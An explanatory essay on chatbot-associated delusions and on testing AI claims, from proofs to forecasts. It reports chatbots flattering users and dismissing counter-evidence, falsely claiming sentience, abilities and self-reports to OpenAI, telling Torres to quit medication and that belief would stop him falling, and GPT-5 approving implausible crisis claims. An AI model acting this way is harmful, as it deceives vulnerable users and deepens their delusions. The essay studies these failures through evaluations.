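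The chatbot also weakened a warning that might have helped Brooks. His older brother visited, was shocked and told him to snap out of it. Brooks, who by then trusted ChatGPT more than he trusted his brother, reported this to it. ChatGPT replied with a long message explaining his brother's reaction and arguing that Brooks was not having delusions of grandeur. It added that "not everyone is ready to glimpse what's under the veil".

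Brooks could understand why a famous astronomer might ignore him, but he found it harder to explain why dozens of junior researchers had not replied when he told them he had a message from aliens. On 24 May he realised that his earlier questions to Gemini had been leading, and he went back to it. Gemini told him that ChatGPT was probably mirroring his excitement and had not solved the problems it claimed to have solved. For half an hour he passed each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT said that the discovery was not real.

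Gemini's assessment was only another chatbot's output, and Gemini had given him encouraging answers days earlier. This time it was correct, apparently because he had asked how likely the theory was to be wrong instead of how important it would be if it were right.

After the confession, ChatGPT said it had reported itself to OpenAI and that a real person was reviewing the conversation. *AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户* (Nolan, 2025), an article for Fortune China, describes an analysis of the log by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Adler found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their conversation to the company. It was therefore still claiming a power it lacked while apologising for its earlier claims. Brooks is now suing OpenAI.

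### Eugene Torres and the false universe

Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before he asked it about the idea that reality is a computer simulation, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in June 2025. It told him that he was one of a few souls placed in a false world to wake it from within, and that he could escape by freeing his mind. On its advice he gave up prescribed medicines, took more ketamine and withdrew from friends and family. A later confession from the chatbot did not free him from its influence.

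Torres also asked the chatbot whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he completely believed he could. It answered that, with true belief, he would not fall. The claim is impossible to refute, because any failure could be blamed on insufficient belief.

When Torres suspected that ChatGPT was lying, it agreed that it had manipulated him and said it had done the same to twelve other people and was now reforming itself morally. Torres accepted this story too. When Hill's report appeared, he believed that ChatGPT was sentient and that he had a duty to protect its morality.

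When the chatbot confessed to the two men, it was probably just agreeing with them again. Each man accused it of deceiving him, and it responded with a detailed account of the deception. Brooks also had other reasons to doubt his discovery, because Gemini had argued against it and he could see that strangers were ignoring it. Torres was relying mostly on the chatbot's new story.

### Blake Lemoine's interview with LaMDA

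Technical knowledge does not always prevent this kind of belief. Blake Lemoine, whose job at Google included testing LaMDA for offensive language, announced in 2022 that it was sentient. Google said it had reviewed his evidence and found that it did not support the claim. The company later dismissed him, but he did not change his mind.

LaMDA made its famous statement that it was a person in reply to a leading question. Lemoine had told it that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. Because the question invited a "yes", the answer was weak evidence of sentience. There was also no agreed test that could prove Lemoine's claim wrong, as there was for Brooks's claim to have broken a code.

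### What 19 chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* provides the most detailed evidence on such conversations. It studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, or whose relatives did. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, nine involved AI sentience and four involved supernatural powers. The chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics led one user to believe they had invented a way to see the future, and they decided to notify space agencies.

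The researchers could not read and classify every message, so they gave the task to a version of Gemini. It scored how well each message fitted descriptions such as "the assistant implies or claims it is sentient". Human raters then checked 20 messages for each description. The table shows the results for the descriptions closest to the subject here, with the number of the model's positive classifications that a majority of raters confirmed:

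| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Confirmed by raters |
|---|---|---|
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Claimed abilities it lacked | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Dismissed counter-evidence | 2.7% | no positives in the sample |

(The percentages are averages of the 19 users' individual rates. This stops one user, who supplied nearly a third of all the messages, from dominating the result.)

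The figure for sentience is the most reliable of these. The high figures for abilities and grand significance probably include many false alarms. If the raters' small samples were typical, the true rates would be about 20% for claims of sentience, 13% for claims of abilities the chatbot lacked and 12% for claims of grand significance. These corrections are rough, because each depends on 13 or 14 messages and the raters often disagreed. The researchers also thought that the raters had wrongly rejected at least one claim of ability.

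"I love you" counted as a claim of sentience, so the 21.2% includes messages that did not say the chatbot was conscious. Claims to abilities the chatbot lacked included physical acts, access to private data and promises of confidentiality that it could not keep.

The rate for dismissing counter-evidence may be low because the model missed many examples, since the check of 20 messages could not show how well it recognised them. Users may also have seldom offered evidence for the chatbots to dismiss. Chatbots still dismissed counter-evidence at least five times in 16 of the 19 logs. When one user brought articles and the views of people they knew into a discussion of AI sentience, the chatbot dismissed them and said the user was in danger for having discovered something that others wanted to suppress. Even one dismissal can matter a great deal if it comes when someone is about to stop believing,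 as Brooks's brother might have found.

The study found signs of sycophancy in most of the chatbots' messages. It gives the share as more than 80% in its introduction but more than 70% in a chart caption.

After a chatbot claimed or implied sentience, the rest of the conversation was, on average, more than 50% longer than after other messages at the same stage. The claims may have kept people talking, but people fascinated by machine consciousness would probably write more about it anyway. When a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely as usual to claim sentience within the next three messages.

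All 19 users or their families had agreed to share the logs, and many of the users came from a support group. Some had already appeared in news stories, so the study and the press reports are not fully independent. The researchers also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so every log contained one by design. Where the model was known, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. Most importantly, the study had no comparison logs from ordinary users, so it can't show whether these chatbots claimed sentience more often than chatbots usually do, or whether such claims helped produce the delusions.

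### Do newer models behave better?

Most of the logs came from one model, so the behaviour they record might already be out of date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5, in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another AI model played a user with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or pseudoscientific ideas. Research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

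On the ordinary ChatGPT website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. GPT-5 was still sycophantic nearly once per turn, more often than it pushed back. The models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked around the fourth turn, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. GPT-5 also had trouble judging what was really happening. In one test, the simulated user kept typing while claiming to be calling a crisis line, then in an ambulance, then in hospital, and GPT-5 responded approvingly each time.

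Researchers usually test models through an API, a connection for software developers, but Kirgis and colleagues found that this can give misleading results. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, whereas GPT-5 did slightly better through the API. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API, but by October the ratio had reversed. An evaluation can therefore go out of date within weeks, even if the model keeps its name.

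Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real conversations instead of simulated ones. They took 589 passages, most of about 20 messages, from the logs of 18 of the users described above. At each point where a user had written something, they asked a different model to reply to the conversation so far. An AI judge then checked the reply for the behaviour that the passage had originally contained. These are the results for delusional content, which includes endorsing a delusion, mystical talk of awakening, and false claims of sentience or ability:

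| Model | Replies with delusional content |
|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.20, without extra reasoning | about 70% |

The 86.2% is a poor baseline because the researchers chose these passages for their bad behaviour, so new replies should be somewhat better by chance. GPT-4o wrote most of the originals, yet it fell to 50.3% when it answered again. The original chatbots may also have had hidden instructions or memories of earlier chats that the test did not reproduce. Comparing GPT-4o's 50.3% with GPT-5.4's 15.6% is fairer, and shows a large improvement.

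But newer and larger models did not always do better. GPT-4o did worse than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, and the larger Gemini 2.5 model did worse than the smaller one. More reasoning before a reply made little difference. Qwen3.5 often justified its replies by treating the conversation as fiction. Its reasoning included the statement that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story it was alive through the user's love. A user who no longer treats the conversation as a story will not see that distinction.

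Each additional 100 messages of earlier conversation raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points, even after Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often the earlier replies had contained such content. People like Brooks exchange thousands of messages. The test could not show how users would have reacted to the better replies, because the next message always came from the original log. A firm "no" early on might have ended some of these conversations, or led the user to switch to a more agreeable chatbot.

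### How common are such beliefs?

No one has measured how many people hold an unfounded belief because a chatbot claimed something about itself or its discoveries. The most widely cited figure is OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) put this at about 560,000 people and note that nobody outside OpenAI has checked the estimate.

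OpenAI's estimate could be much too high or much too low as a measure of how many people chatbots have misled. In any group of 800 million people, some will be psychotic or manic in a given week for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Because these conditions are rare, even a low rate of false alarms could also inflate the count. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one in 2,000 unaffected users, those errors would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000 cases. On the other hand, someone who calmly believes that a chatbot has found a new law of physics may show no sign of mania and never be counted.

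Support groups and clinics see cases in more detail but miss most of the people who might be affected. The Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, supplied some of the 19 logs. Any count of its members leaves out people who still believe the chatbot and those who have recovered but told nobody. It also cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how many users would have come forward if they had been harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* mentions a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Such notes record chatbot use only if the patient mentions it or the psychiatrist asks.

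Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10–20% of American adults said that AI systems were already conscious. They also describe a study of 3,500 people in ten countries, of whom 68% rated GPT-4o as human-like and 90% as intelligent. People found it human-like mainly because the conversation flowed and it seemed to understand their point of view, rather than because of anything that philosophers treat as a sign of consciousness.

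Even 10% is more than 100 times OpenAI's 0.07%. The two figures cover different populations and can't be compared exactly, but the gap suggests that most people who think AI is conscious do not have a crisis over it. For many of them, the idea may be what Mercier calls a reflective belief, one they profess but do little about. We also can't tell from the poll whether they got the idea from a chatbot, from films or from their own reasoning. The share of people who believe in machine consciousness is therefore a poor measure of how many have had an experience like Lemoine's or Torres's.

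### Do chatbots cause delusions or only shape them?

Psychiatrists disagree about whether chatbots can make a healthy person delusional or only shape the delusions of someone who was already becoming ill. The press calls these cases "AI psychosis". Au Yeung and colleagues prefer "AI-associated psychosis", because nobody has established that chatbots cause the psychosis.

People have long built delusions around new technology. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Later patients had similar beliefs about radio, television and the internet, but few people would conclude that radio caused schizophrenia. A person who is becoming manic may sleep less, have grand ideas and want to discuss them all night, and a chatbot is always available. Heavy chatbot use could therefore be a symptom of the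 illness, even if it looks like the cause to someone who reads the log afterwards.

A chatbot can respond to a user's belief by adding details, naming the theory and suggesting whom to warn, whereas someone who thinks the radio is sending her messages has to supply their meaning herself. Au Yeung and colleagues compare the exchange with a chatbot to *folie à deux*, in which two people who are close come to share a delusion. They also find that the reported cases look unlike typical chronic psychosis, because the patients mostly have delusions and seldom the hallucinations or disordered speech that often accompany them. Many cases begin with everyday use, as Brooks's and Torres's did, and the beliefs become stranger over time.

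Another argument for causation is that an unusually high proportion of the reported cases seem to be first episodes of psychosis, according to evidence cited in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026). If chatbots only gave new themes to old illnesses, one would expect more patients with a long history. But every psychotic illness has a first episode, and some of these might have happened without a chatbot. Doctors and journalists may also be more likely to report a case when the patient was previously well, because the chatbot then stands out as an explanation. The finding is some evidence that chatbots contribute, but not strong evidence.

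Individual cases rarely settle the question because so much changes at once. Torres was taking ketamine. Brooks was sleeping badly and, near the end, smoking cannabis compulsively with the chatbot's encouragement. The order of events helps a little in Brooks's case, because he was obsessed within 48 hours and the heavy smoking came more than two weeks later.

Brooks's recovery also suggests that "delusion" may not always be the right word. Psychiatrists define delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change despite conflicting evidence. Brooks resisted his brother's warning, but he gave up his theory soon after he asked a neutral question and got a clear answer. Much like the simulated rational users, he seems to have drawn a false conclusion from evidence that an agreeable chatbot had chosen and invented for him. Other people in the logs may have been seriously ill, and one died by suicide.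 A single label may therefore cover both people who were misled and people whose illness the chatbot made worse.

Au Yeung and colleagues argue that recognising a distinct condition would prompt doctors to ask about chatbot use, help researchers count cases consistently and put pressure on developers. But they also warn that it could turn a handful of anecdotes into an official syndrome, stigmatise patients and draw attention away from other harms. Existing diagnoses may be enough, and doctors could record chatbot use as something that triggered or prolonged an episode. They can ask about a patient's use of technology without waiting for a new diagnosis.

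Better evidence would come from following many users over time and recording their mental health before heavy use began. Changes that make chatbots less agreeable could also provide evidence. If agreeableness causes some of these episodes, new cases should become rarer among users of the changed chatbots. If chatbots only influence what the episodes are about, the number of episodes should stay about the same, but fewer should involve a sentient machine or a discovery made with ChatGPT.

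## What would prove such a claim, and what makes people check?

Allan Brooks thought he had broken the encryption that protects banks, and one of the experts he wrote to sent him some puzzles to crack. Not every claim can be tested this easily, but hardly anyone could solve these puzzles without having broken the codes, so they could expose his mistake. Few of his own checks could have done that.

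### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

Suppose a chatbot claims that it can split large numbers into their prime factors. Someone factoring 8,051 by hand, trying each prime in order, would reach the first factor, 83, on the 23rd try. If the chatbot gives her the answer 83 × 97, she can check it with one multiplication. For a well-chosen 600-digit number, no published method could feasibly find the factors on today's computers, but a laptop can multiply them instantly. A correct answer would therefore be excellent evidence of a new ability, even from a source with a terrible reputation, as long as nobody had given it the factors.

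A proof written in Lean has the same advantage. Lean is a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small part of the software, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

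Whether the proof is valid doesn't depend on how often the AI failed before finding it. OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem (famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize) and several others. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents and produced roughly 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text, many of which must have gone into ideas that led nowhere. Failures matter much more when an AI claims to predict the future.

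### Forecasts recorded in advance

An AI that claims to predict share prices or earthquakes can support that claim only with its record of past forecasts. The record is useful evidence if somebody wrote down each forecast before the event, the wording was clear enough to settle whether it came true, and none of the failures have been left out.

The record also has to beat what an ordinary forecaster could achieve. Correctly predicting "There will be an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more somewhere in the world next week" takes no special foresight, because the statement is almost always true. One common measure of forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. In a town where it rains on one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 0% chance of rain every day is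 right 90% of the time and scores 0.10. Someone who forecasts 10% every day scores 0.09, knowing only the local average. A chatbot with special foresight would have to score below 0.09 by more than luck could explain.

#### Ten correct forecasts out of ten

A dishonest forecaster can create an impressive record without any foresight. He writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share will rise the next day and the other half that it will fall. He then drops the 512 people who received the wrong forecast and divides the rest in the same way. After ten rounds, one person has received ten correct forecasts in a row.

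Suppose she tells her friends. Her story is true and she has no motive to lie, so their usual checks on honesty and competence won't help. But the forecaster's method guaranteed that somebody would have this story to tell, so it gives them no reason to think he can predict anything. They would need to know how many people he wrote to and what the others saw.

For the woman herself, the record is real evidence, because she had only one chance in 1,024 of being the lucky recipient. Whether it should convince her depends on how likely she thought such a power was beforehand. If one in 100 people who send share tips to strangers could predict the market perfectly, she should now be about 91% confident that this sender can. If the figure is one in 100,000, which still seems generous, ten successes should raise her confidence only to about 1%. She could learn far more by finding another recipient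 and comparing letters.

A chatbot with many users can produce such witnesses by chance. Its answers vary between conversations, and people ask about different shares on different days. If a million users each asked ten rise-or-fall questions and every answer was an independent guess, about 977 users would get ten correct answers and nearly 9,800 would get nine. As many users would get ten wrong answers as ten correct ones, but they would probably lose interest, while some of the lucky users would post screenshots. A reader could then find hundreds of sincere witnesses who had never met, even though nobody had tried to deceive anyone.

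### Demonstrations on a sceptic's terms

Some powers are easier to test by demonstration, as long as the person claiming them does not control the conditions. In *A Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (1985), the physicist Shawn Carlson gave astrologers a person's birth chart and three personality profiles, one of which belonged to that person. The astrologers expected to choose the right profile at least half the time, but they did so only about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

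A similar test would work for a chatbot that claims to read character. A user could give it writing samples from herself and two friends, remove the names from its three portraits and ask her family to match them to the right people. She should also repeat the test with an ordinary chatbot, using the same samples, because her family might match its portraits better than chance too.

The sceptic also has to control what information reaches the system. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst published his investigation of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Hans usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because he had been responding to slight movements that questioners made unknowingly. Chatbot users can reveal the answer they want even more easily, by asking leading questions or by having told the chatbot months ago what they hope is true.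 Having a stranger ask the questions from a new account would remove most of these clues.

### Claims with no agreed test

No demonstration of this sort can settle whether a chatbot is conscious, because people who disagree about consciousness also disagree about what a conscious machine would do differently. In 2017 the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner suggested testing whether a machine with no access to human writing about consciousness could grasp ideas such as an afterlife or swapping bodies. Today's chatbots have been trained on a lot of such writing, so they can discuss these ideas whether or not they have any experiences. Even if a machine without that access passed the test, a sceptic could still deny that this showed consciousness.

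People can sometimes test the other claims that accompany a claim of special status. If a chatbot says it was sent to a user and can see her future, she can write down its predictions and check whether they come true. Repeated failures would not prove that nobody sent it, but she would lose one of her main reasons for believing that someone did.

### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that tracks these problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also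 publicised the results, acknowledged this, and Weil deleted his post.

The words "found solutions" fit a discovery and a successful search equally well. Weil's readers had no new proofs to inspect, only the word of a senior executive at the company that made the model. The decisive check was to ask where each solution came from, which was simple, at least for someone who knew the problems well. It took Bloom very little time once he saw the claim.

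Finding forgotten papers was still useful, and the episode was a poor guide to later announcements. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts OpenAI's announcement in May 2026 that an LLM had resolved the unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem posed by Erdős. Anyone who had dismissed all such announcements would have been wrong about that one.

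### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

When OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result on 8 September 2026, it had a verified proof, which is much more than a list of solved problems. Its agents had reached the proof after about 88 hours, and another of its models, GPT-6 Astra, had spent 17 hours turning it into Lean code and verifying it.

Journalists that day gave quite different impressions of how certain the result was. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) presented the solution as fact in its headline, although the article said its importance depended on further scrutiny. It also said the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Stan stressed the missing proof, while TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* noted that mathematicians had not yet independently accepted it. Until outsiders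 could run the code themselves, they had to take OpenAI's word for the Lean check too.

OpenAI published the paper and code within a day. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the claim in the paper was narrower than the announcement had suggested. The proof concerns a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it. The official problem allows this version, but mathematicians also wanted to know what happens without the force.

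#### A correct theorem with a doubtful paper

When Lean accepts a proof, it confirms that the code proves the formal statement it contains, but the accompanying paper may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They wrote a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the faulty proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user told only that Lean had accepted "her proof" might think her own argument was sound.

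Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. In one estimate, the paper needs four more derivatives of the input than of the output (derivatives measure how quickly something changes), but the Lean code needs five, so the code proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the code reaches a different estimate by a different argument. The researchers do not claim the paper is wrong, and they accept that the code shows the theorem is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

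Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, reports on his blog Xena that OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. In a passage of the post quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

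OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Readers who thought it did made much the same mistake as those who took "found solutions" to mean discoveries. In both cases the words were compatible with a smaller achievement, but people assumed the larger one.

#### Four questions about a Lean proof

Buzzard suggested four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, and checkers had an unusually demanding chance to use them eight days later. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had made it with Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. The table summarises the checks in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics):

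| Question | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what people think it means? | They used the version already in Mathlib, which experts had examined |
| Does the code run without errors? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's |
| Does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Several separately written checkers accepted an exported copy |

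The checkers finished in a day, too little time for anyone to have read the proof. Alpöge could not have slipped in an easier problem with the same name, because he had not written Mathlib's statement. A hidden bug could still have made one checker accept an invalid proof, but to go unnoticed it would have had to affect all of them. Andrew Sutherland, who ran checks at MIT, put the chance of something being wrong at "approximately zero", according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*.

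Another proof posted the same day shows how much difference this makes. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis without AI, and one expert had been reading it for months. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that about eight hours after the draft was posted, several readers had used AI models to identify problems in it. People still had to check those reports, but an alleged error in a particular argument is much easier to examine than 940 pages.

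#### What outsiders have verified so far

By December 2026, no known objection threatened the main theorem about forced Navier–Stokes, but the mismatch between the paper and the code remained. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance before it considers awarding a Millennium prize. OpenAI does not intend to claim one. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a solution without the outside force. Two days later, nobody outside their team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

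We have less reason to trust most of the 722 manuscripts than the Riemann proof, because nobody had systematically applied Buzzard's tests to them when he wrote in November. The three retractions show that some manuscripts contained errors, but we can't infer the overall error rate from them because most of the papers have had little scrutiny.

Five physicists accepted the Yang–Mills result on 10 November, but it is still in dispute. The physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, but told Mint that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which remained unpublished. Peter Woit, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the official problem specifically excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless other methods establish further properties of the theory. Even a perfect proof checker could not settle his objection,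 which is about whether OpenAI solved the right problem.

The Riemann proof is the most secure, although the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it.

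### What makes people check?

Few people will ever run a proof checker. Whether ordinary users test a chatbot's claims depends more on what prompts them to think twice.

One of the oldest remedies for confirmation bias is to ask people to imagine the opposite result. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the experiment in which students read conflicting studies of the death penalty. They told some students to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These students no longer favoured the study that agreed with them. Other students, told only to be as objective and unbiased as possible, were as biased as those given no instruction, so people who want to be fair apparently need a procedure to follow.

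The procedure takes a few seconds and would work with a chatbot too. If the chatbot presents a strange coincidence as a sign of its powers, a user can ask herself whether she would have counted the absence of that coincidence as evidence against those powers. But longer lists of objections can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) that people who had to think of ten ways a past event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable. They seem to have taken the difficulty of the task as a sign that there were few alternatives.

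#### Answering before the AI does

Software can make people think first by withholding the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos gave 199 people an AI assistant that suggested how to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some participants had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy mental effort. But participants tended to like the most effective designs least, so a company that competes for users has a reason to leave them out.

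Answering first can also make people too attached to their own answers. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, in *Who Goes First?* (2022), asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The study is small, but it suggests that answering first makes people more independent without necessarily improving their judgement.

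#### Doubts, sources and labels

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how 404 people answering medical questions responded when a chatbot expressed doubt. When the AI began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and gave more correct answers overall. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. These doubts help only if the chatbot expresses them when it is likely to be wrong. In a 2026 test, some models were more confident in their fabrications than in their correct answers. Such a model would express more doubt about its correct answers than about its fabrications.

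*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made participants rely more on the AI, whether its answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, and they can check an answer against its sources.

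Telling people that an AI wrote something does much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants read that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and others saw no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 percentage points, and the labels made no significant difference, although 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

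In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that labeling headlines as AI-generated lowered belief in true ones as well as false ones. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling them "false". An "AI-generated" label shows who wrote a claim, but readers need to know whether anyone has checked it.

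Seeing an AI fail seems to work better than a label. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned that an AI had been wrong on every earlier question seldom gave up a correct answer on its advice. Paying people for accuracy helped less in the film-detail experiments, where AI users still did worse than people without AI. People who stand to lose money become more careful, but they don't necessarily discover where the AI is weak.

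### When people reject what has been proved

Encouraging doubt has a drawback, because some of the claims people doubt are true. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof, which relied heavily on computer calculations, that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible packing of spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% certain it was correct. Their remaining doubt was honest, since they could not check every calculation, and the dispute continued. Hales began a project in 2003 to have a machine check the whole proof, and finished it in 2014.

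Doctors may also do worse by trusting an AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those who had only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the second group. Some physicians may have rejected good advice. Others may not have known how to ask for it, whereas the researchers carefully wrote the instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, offers more direct evidence that experts can be too sceptical, finding that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement.

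Initial doubt about a claim does little harm if people respond properly to proof. Understanding AI reports that expert forecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Suppose someone had started with 10% confidence in the Riemann proof, and thought that a false proof had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing every check that a true one would pass. She should have been about 99% confident after it passed. If she had stayed at 10% because "AI always makes things up", she would have made the same error as a believer who ignores a failed forecast.

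How much proof a user should demand also depends on what she would lose by each mistake. If she would lose C by acting on a false claim and B by ignoring a true one, it makes sense to act when the probability that the claim is true exceeds C ÷ (B + C). Suppose an AI recommends a share, and she would lose $10,000 if it were wrong and gain $1,000 if it were right. She should be at least about 91% confident before she buys. If the AI tells her that a mole might be cancerous, a visit to the doctor costs perhaps $100, and a missed cancer could kill her. Even if she values her life at only $1 million, she should go if she thinks there is more than about one chance in 10,000 that the mole is cancerous.
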